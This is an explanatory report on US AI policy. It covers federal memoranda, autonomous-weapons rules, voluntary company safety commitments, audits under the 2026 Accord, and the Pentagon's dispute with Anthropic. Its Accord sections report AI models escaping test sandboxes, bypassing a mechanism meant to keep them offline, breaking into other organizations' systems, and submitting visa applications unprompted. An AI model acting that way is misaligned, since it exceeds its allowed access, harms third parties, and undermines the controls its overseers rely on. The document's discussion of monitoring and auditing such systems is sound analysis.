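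M-25-21 gives the public no enforceable rights, but the Constitution gives benefit claimants some protection independent of either president's memorandum. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process entitles welfare recipients to notice and a hearing before the government cuts off their payments. Later cases allow a hearing after the cutoff for some other benefits. A court can therefore intervene when an agency stops someone's payments without explanation, but it would do so because the explanation is missing, whether or not the agency had tested its software.

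### The order against "woke AI"

Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to meet two standards. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate its answers in favor of what Trump calls dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as his main example. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

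Agencies enforce the order through their contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order covers only language models, and a vendor can meet much of the neutrality standard by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a later directive describes the order more broadly, as keeping agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

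One of Trump's examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers. If the cause was a hidden instruction to show a diverse group in every picture, a museum employee who asked for the signers of the Constitution would get a false picture without knowing why. The vendor could remove the instruction, limit it to pictures of imaginary people, or disclose it. Disclosure would address the complaint about hidden ideology, but the picture would still be inaccurate, so the vendor might also have to fix the inaccuracy under the truth-seeking standard.

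Critics object that the order is itself ideological. It names DEI as a dogma and gives no example from the political right, and officials appointed by the president will help decide what counts as neutral. A vendor that stops a hiring model from ranking women lower might worry that an official would call the change DEI, even though anti-discrimination law could require it. Many companies also sell nearly the same model to everyone, so a change made to keep a federal contract could affect what private users read.

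Defenders of the order reply that the government is a customer and may choose what it buys. Few people would want a tax agency's chatbot to promote a political party. The restriction on ideological judgments covers only intentional ones, so a vendor does not have to prove that its model is free of all bias, which no developer could do. Trump also told the budget office to account for technical limits and to give vendors some freedom in how they comply.

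Whether the condition is constitutional depends on how far it reaches. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court distinguished conditions that define what federal money pays for from conditions that control a recipient's speech elsewhere. A standard for the version of a model that an agency uses looks like a condition on what the money pays for. A company would have a much better case if officials punished it for answers its public chatbot gave to private customers. The main danger in the order is therefore selective enforcement, because "ideological" is vague enough for an official to use as a pretext against a vendor.

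### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The budget office's memoranda do not cover AI in national security systems, for which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have separate rules. The oldest is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which Ash Carter, Obama's deputy secretary of defense, signed on November 21, 2012. The directive put a binding limit on military autonomy nearly four years before the Obama administration's report advised against broad AI regulation. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as a software error that causes a weapon to fire at the wrong target.

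The directive applies different rules depending on what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.
- A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

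A weapon's category depends on how the military uses it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. That approval step makes the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon, and a commander who removed it would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

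Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the undersecretary for research in the first and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second. They examine whether the weapon has passed realistic tests, whether it will stop or prompt a human for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and whether its use would be lawful. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these reviews, and neither do supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these two reviews, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

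Under Biden, the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) calls this the first major update since 2012 and reports that the update created a working group to help with the senior reviews. An official quoted by Breaking Defense called the revision "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

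The main standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive has no fixed definition of "appropriate". American diplomats defended this in 2016, arguing that the right level varies with the situation. A ship's crew under attack by 30 missiles cannot approve each interception, but an officer planning a raid for the next day has time to examine every target. A flexible standard can fit both cases, but it makes a violation hard to prove.

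Just Security illustrates the difficulty with a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The attack seems semi-autonomous because an operator selected the formation. By the time the drones arrive, however, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose and who would be responsible if they hit something else.

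Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, if they pass the reviews. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, and of no Pentagon statement ruling one out.

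Software that helps people choose targets is harder to fit into these categories. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude helped direct 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in the early days of the war, reportedly because of outdated data. Having a person approve every strike would prevent such a mistake only if that person had the time and information to check the list of targets.

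In recommendation 23 of the 2016 report, Obama's advisers asked the government to complete a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with the laws of war. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, so a government-wide policy could also have covered armed drones operated by the CIA. The administration left office three months later without publishing one. The National Science and Technology Council had also criticized "meaningful human control", the standard some other countries preferred, as undefined. The same criticism applies to the American standard of appropriate human judgment.

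### National security AI under Biden and Trump

On October 24, 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, later known as NSM-25, with a framework that applied to national security systems throughout the government. The framework went further than Directive 3000.09 because it prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to:

- track or profile people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech
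- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

For other sensitive uses, such as identifying someone as a suspected terrorist, the framework required risk assessments, testing and human oversight. Some prohibitions were narrower than they sound. An agency that tracked a protester because of both a speech and a travel record could argue that it had not done so "solely" because of the speech. The framework still gave agency lawyers a written list to check projects against, and it applied to target selection and surveillance software that the weapons directive does not clearly cover.

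Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, three days after he signed the order on testing frontier models. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It forbids these agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

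The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance is already illegal. Biden's list named specific practices, some of which might otherwise have been legal. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the new memorandum for lacking a framework for protecting rights, and for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens" when the Constitution protects many noncitizens too.

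The White House says it made the change because Biden's memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Its fact sheet does not identify the mandates. NSPM-11 also argues that rival countries use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", so an American force that waits for approvals could fall behind. This is a better argument against slow reviews than against banning particular uses, because a ban on tracking people for their political speech does not delay a missile defense system.

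NSPM-11 is stricter with vendors. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, unless an agency head grants an exception of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client advisory, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), lists this among its main points for AI providers.

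The vendor rules also weaken the restrictions that AI companies place on government use of their products. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had already adopted a policy in January that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to its dispute with Anthropic. A democratic argument for this policy is that voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. But if companies may not restrict lawful uses, only the law and the government's own policies limit how it uses AI, and Trump removed the most detailed of those policies in June.

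Commentators disagree about the memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the memorandum and the June testing order as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance" than Trump took in 2025. Both readings have some support, because the administration wants more control over AI suppliers and the reliability of their systems but has put fewer specific limits on what officials may do with those systems.

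### Which limits remain in force

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version seems to have been publicly announced by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies. A policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due the same day, so some current limits may be secret.

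| Limit | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 | Civilian agencies, except independent regulators | In force |
| M-24-10 | Federal agencies, outside national security systems | Replaced in April 2025 |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies, outside national security systems; intelligence agencies are exempt from its minimum checks | In force |
| "Woke AI" order | Agencies that buy language models and, through contracts, their vendors | In force |
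| Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | Apparently in force in its 2023 version, with a rewrite due |
| NSM-25 and its prohibited uses | National security agencies | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies and, through contracts, their vendors | In force |

The rewrite of the weapons directive worries some members of Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump ordered it. He warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. That supports frequent revision, which the annual reviews would provide, but it does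 not show that testing should be shorter.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned about the rewrite because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in accurate weapons, but less incentive to limit surveillance or to question a target list that a reliable system has produced from old data. Horowitz still wanted Congress to put human decision-making about the use of force into law.

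The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The first two prohibitions resemble ones that Trump rescinded with NSM-25, but they would be much harder to remove from a statute. The bill does not define appropriate human judgment, so the Pentagon would still have to decide what it involves.

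## Voluntary company commitments of 2023 and 2026

Biden and Trump both asked AI companies for safety promises that no law required. Sixteen companies made eight promises to Biden's White House in 2023 and 2024, and researchers later found public evidence for only about half of what they had promised. Trump signed a shorter agreement with six companies in September 2026. It relies on outside auditors, whom the companies have until December 31 to hire.

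### How a voluntary commitment works

Officials and companies negotiate a short text, often based on practices some of the companies already follow. The White House then announces it, usually with the executives present. The text is not a contract, because American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and neither president did. Nobody checks whether a company keeps its commitments unless the text assigns someone to do so.

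A company that breaks its promise can lose the trust of customers and staff, and perhaps the goodwill of the White House. It also risks legal action if it has misled consumers or investors, especially if the promise was precise. A regulator could easily show that a company never hired the auditor it had promised, but would struggle to show that its safety controls were not "robust".

### The eight promises to Biden

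On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to:

- test models before release, using both their own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal employees
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
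- help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
- give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy
- build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

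The promises in the July text that concerned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a new model about as good as GPT-4 without running the promised tests. The watermarking promise did not cover text, which made up most of what chatbots produced.

Some promises were also easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but it is much harder to tell whether it has given "priority" to research on bias, because the text set no budget or number of studies.

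The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering largely the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations exist, so the promises remain in effect under their own terms.

### How well the companies kept them

The main study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They broke the eight promises into specific criteria and scored each of the 16 companies on the share of criteria it met, based on what they could find that it had disclosed.

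The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54 percent (16 × 17 ÷ 5).

The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a score of zero does not show that a company left its weights unprotected. A company has good reason not to describe its defenses in detail, but it could name a security standard it meets or publish an outside assessor's conclusion without helping a thief. The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about safety. Two years after the first companies signed, outsiders could not tell whether most of them had kept their promise to protect their weights, one of the most important commitments for national security.

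A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed what a company did. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before the White House asked it to, so it would have earned some of its points anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended more specific promises, clearer responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI product, and disclosures that others can verify.

### The Accord of September 2026

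Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk signed for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. The chief executives of the other four companies also signed: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX, which owns xAI. Five of the six companies had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the Accord.

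The title is misleading because "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for AI in general. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use it that way too. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged. The text has a plainer heading, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promised to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

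1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should stop models from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
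4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

The promise about other computer systems responds to recent accidents. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The Accord's controls apply during training, a period that the government's pre-release testing largely misses.

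Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading developers already had controls of the kind the Accord describes. These controls did not always work. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in August that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The promises about checking the controls are therefore the more useful ones.

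Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked about misuse of the models, he said "we are going to nab them" and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball noted that he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to act against a company that misleads the public about its safety promises.

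### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. The FTC therefore has a part in overseeing the Accord after all, though Trump has not said that the agency will treat a broken promise as deception.

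The White House AI task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and its aims include preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The report is therefore due in the first half of February 2027, depending on when the 120 days began.

The Force's first task came from an accident. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force then told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That language is much stronger than anything in the Accord. But a task force cannot create a legal duty to report unless a statute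 gives it the power, so a company that did not report an incident would mainly risk angering the administration.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when members of the Force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies agreed to do:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What it can still decide |
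|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor, and when the audit ends |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the work takes |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict the standards are |
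| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the meeting happens on time |

The White House's wording is weaker on the board meeting than on the rest. Its statement says each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

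### What an auditor can establish

Under the Accord, the auditor is to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Auditors usually compare what a company does with a published standard, such as the accounting rules used in financial audits, which investors can look up. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls.

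Even without a published standard, an auditor can confirm that a control exists, test whether it works and find out whether staff fixed the faults they knew about. But it cannot judge whether the control is good enough. Suppose one company's alarm goes off when a model gives any practical help with growing a dangerous virus, and a competitor's goes off only when the model gives complete instructions. Both alarms could work as intended and pass the audit, though the second would miss far more harmful answers.

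Rare failures are also hard to detect. Suppose a company runs 20,000 safety tests and has a rule that no model may reach the internet during a test. An auditor examines 59 randomly chosen tests and finds no violations. If models had broken the rule in 5 percent of all tests, the chance of finding no violations in the sample would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the violation rate is below 5 percent, but that still allows for almost 1,000 violations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 tests and find no violations. Automatic logs would let the auditor check all 20,000, as long as the models being tested could not alter the logs.

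The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they could adopt a shared standard. They could start from an existing one, such as the framework for AI safety audits that Deutscher describes, which a startup called AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large businesses. Developers know best how their controls fail, but they have an interest in a standard they can easily pass. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" safety standards two weeks after the signing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026), although Microsoft had not joined the Accord.

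The auditors may also lack independence. The pact names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, so each company chooses its own and presumably pays it. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 that inspects the audit firms of listed companies and can punish them. No similar board inspects AI auditors. Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028, but those will also test a company against its own procedures.

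### Who sees the results

Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to the committee of directors. The companies did not promise to publish them or give them to the government, although they wrote that the four layers would give "the public confidence" in the technology. A company can therefore announce only the audits it passes. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2023 promises, which they could check only where companies had chosen to disclose information.

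A private report can still be useful inside a company, because an auditor who reports to independent directors can get a safety warning past the executives. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who received such a warning would have a reason to act, because shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, though such suits rarely succeed. This protection is weaker at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

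Publishing audits also has a drawback. Duball mentions a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. If plaintiffs could read every audit, companies might hire less thorough auditors or ask them to put less in writing. A short public summary of the standard used, the auditor's conclusion and any serious faults not yet fixed would partly avoid this problem.

### The two agreements compared

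| Question | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | Seven companies at first, 16 in the end | Six companies |
| Which models? | In the July text, mostly generative models more powerful than any then released | "Frontier models", with no threshold |
| Which dangers? | Weapons, hacking, theft of weights, fake content, bias and loss of privacy | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems |
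| Who checks? | Outside experts help test models, but nobody checks the promises | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| What does the public learn? | Reports on new models' abilities and limits | Nothing that the companies promised to publish |
| What is the penalty? | None | None |

Biden's version covered more companies and kinds of harm and promised the public more information, but Trump's has better arrangements for verification. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the voluntary testing program of June 2026 as a continuation of Biden's approach, with a new focus on cybersecurity and national security. The Accord continues Biden's approach less directly, because the companies promised to have their controls audited but did not repeat the 2023 promise to have outsiders test their models.

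### Speed and the freedom to leave

The main argument for voluntary terms is that they are quick to agree and easy to change. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Congress has been slow. A House task force published its AI recommendations in December 2024, and less than two years later, according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said they had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. If the six companies meet their deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

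Companies can also revise voluntary terms to cover unexpected dangers. In 2023, officials worried about what people might do with a model, and the commitments barely covered a model that breaks into another company's systems during a test. The 2026 signatories could add that danger without a change to any statute.

The same flexibility lets a company weaken a promise or leave, and neither agreement requires it to give notice or explain why. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed its 2023 commitments from the web page that tracks its safety promises. The company replied that it still stood by them. Outsiders had no official record to check, and no agency was responsible for asking about the change. Amazon, Microsoft and every foreign developer have even less to explain under the Accord because they never signed it.

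Obama had said two weeks before the signing that voluntary standards would not be enough. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Competition puts pressure on voluntary promises because a company that delays a model to repair a control loses sales to one that does not. The Accord's signatories promised to fix problems, but not to hold back a model until they had done so.

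The signatories disagree with the White House about what comes next. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu and Duball. The text allows for either view, since the companies wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

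Biden set a precedent for turning such promises into rules when he introduced a reporting requirement three months after the first companies promised him they would test their models. After Trump revoked the requirement, the companies' promise to test remained, but they no longer had to tell officials what they found.

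## What the government can compel companies to do

The six companies that signed the 2026 Accord can leave it at any time, but they must still obey federal law. Trump was partly right when he wrote in September 2026 that the government already had great power over AI companies. Federal officials can demand information, punish deception and hacking, stop buying a product and restrict its export. Congress did not write any of the laws behind these powers to govern the release of AI models, so officials have had to stretch some of them to cover it.

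### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to help the military get supplies. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when he considers it necessary to administer the act, including to study whether American industry can support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The prison term might deter executives at a large AI developer more than the fine, which the company could easily pay.

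Bloomberg reported in 2011 that Obama's Commerce Department had used this power to require telecommunications companies to list the foreign-made equipment in their networks, as part of a search for Chinese spying. Biden's 2023 order applied the same power to developers of AI models above its computing threshold. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. The revocation did not change the act, so a later president could make the same demand.

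Critics doubted that the act allowed Biden's demand, arguing that Congress wanted presidents to learn what industry could produce, not to supervise the safety of commercial software. They could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Biden's defenders could reply that he only asked a few companies for information and left them free to sell their models. The military also uses these models, so it has an interest in knowing whether a foreign government could steal them. That reply justifies asking how companies protect a model's weights better than it justifies asking for the results of every safety test. No company seems to have sued over the reports, so the question remains open.

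The act also lets the president make a company accept defense contracts and fill them before its other orders. Trump used this power in March 2020 to press General Motors to make ventilators. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions on their use, but he did not carry out the threat.

Such an order might not have worked. Commerce Department regulations allow a supplier to reject one if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same software under a different contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy on the Pentagon's systems, so removing the policy would not have required a new product.

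### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that applies to most companies, whether or not they use AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer that advertises a dangerous model honestly may not be deceiving anyone, so the FTC would have to show that releasing it was unfair.

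A first violation usually leads to an FTC order to change the practice, and breaking that order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. Complying with the order can also be expensive. In January 2021, during the last days of Trump's first term, the FTC announced a settlement that required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures.

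The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested the effects of companion chatbots on children. Trump had dropped Biden's reporting rule for frontier models eight months earlier, but his FTC still required companies to report on this narrower subject.

The clearest change between administrations concerns Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that Rytr's review-writing tool added specific details that users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The three Democratic commissioners voted for the case and the two Republicans opposed it. One of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the tool had lawful uses and that the FTC was punishing Rytr for what its customers might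 do. A final order in December barred the company from selling a review-writing service.

In his AI action plan of July 2025, Trump told the FTC to reconsider past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. By then he had fired both remaining Democratic commissioners and made Ferguson chairman. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law.

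The two sides disagreed about whether a company is responsible when customers can easily misuse its tool. A restaurant customer might use such a tool to tidy up an honest opinion, but someone who had never eaten there could use it to make up an account of a meal. The FTC could have ordered Rytr to stop adding invented details and let it keep the rest of the service. That would have dealt with much of the harm while affecting honest users less.

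Companies can predict the FTC's response to plain falsehoods much more easily. In April 2025, Trump's FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado had advertised the detector as 98 percent accurate, but a test put the figure at 53 percent. Both administrations have brought such cases.

### Criminal priorities in the 2026 testing order

In section 4 of the 2026 testing order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit other crimes during a break-in. He cited three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and did not create a new crime, which only Congress can do. Wire fraud, which covers schemes to cheat people by electronic communication, carries up to 20 years in prison. Penalties for computer fraud range from a year to decades, depending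 on the harm and the offender's record.

The difficult cases involve AI agents that act without precise instructions. Suppose a company gives an agent a password to a supplier's database so it can check prices, and the agent also copies a customer list that the password lets it open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not by itself violate the main computer-fraud law, so copying the list would probably not exceed authorized access. If the agent guessed an administrator's password to reach the list, the access would be unauthorized.

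Prosecutors would still have to prove that a person intended the unauthorized access. An employee who told the agent to get the list by any means would be far more exposed to prosecution than one who asked it to compare prices. For the same reason, the law is better suited to prosecuting people who hack with AI than developers whose models break into other systems during a test. Ropes & Gray nonetheless advises companies to check whether their agents' access controls put the company at risk of prosecution.

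Earlier administrations also set priorities under the computer-fraud law. Obama's Justice Department used it to charge five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014. In 2022, Biden's Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge researchers who look for security flaws in good faith. A new administration can change such priorities quickly, but prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so a company that one administration ignores could be prosecuted under the next.

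### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a contract. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

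The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms or be excluded. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal decision on March 3.

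Hegseth relied on two laws meant to keep compromised products out of sensitive systems. The penalty under both is lost business, with no fine or prison term. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It had to challenge the two decisions in different courts. The 2018 law gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

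The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might limit a military operation. In an internal memorandum, it warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat, and complained that the company had questioned Claude's use in one operation and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the decision on similar grounds, arguing that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders.

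Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage future versions.

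The two courts reached opposite results:

| Question | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the court apply? | A defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 supply-chain security law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
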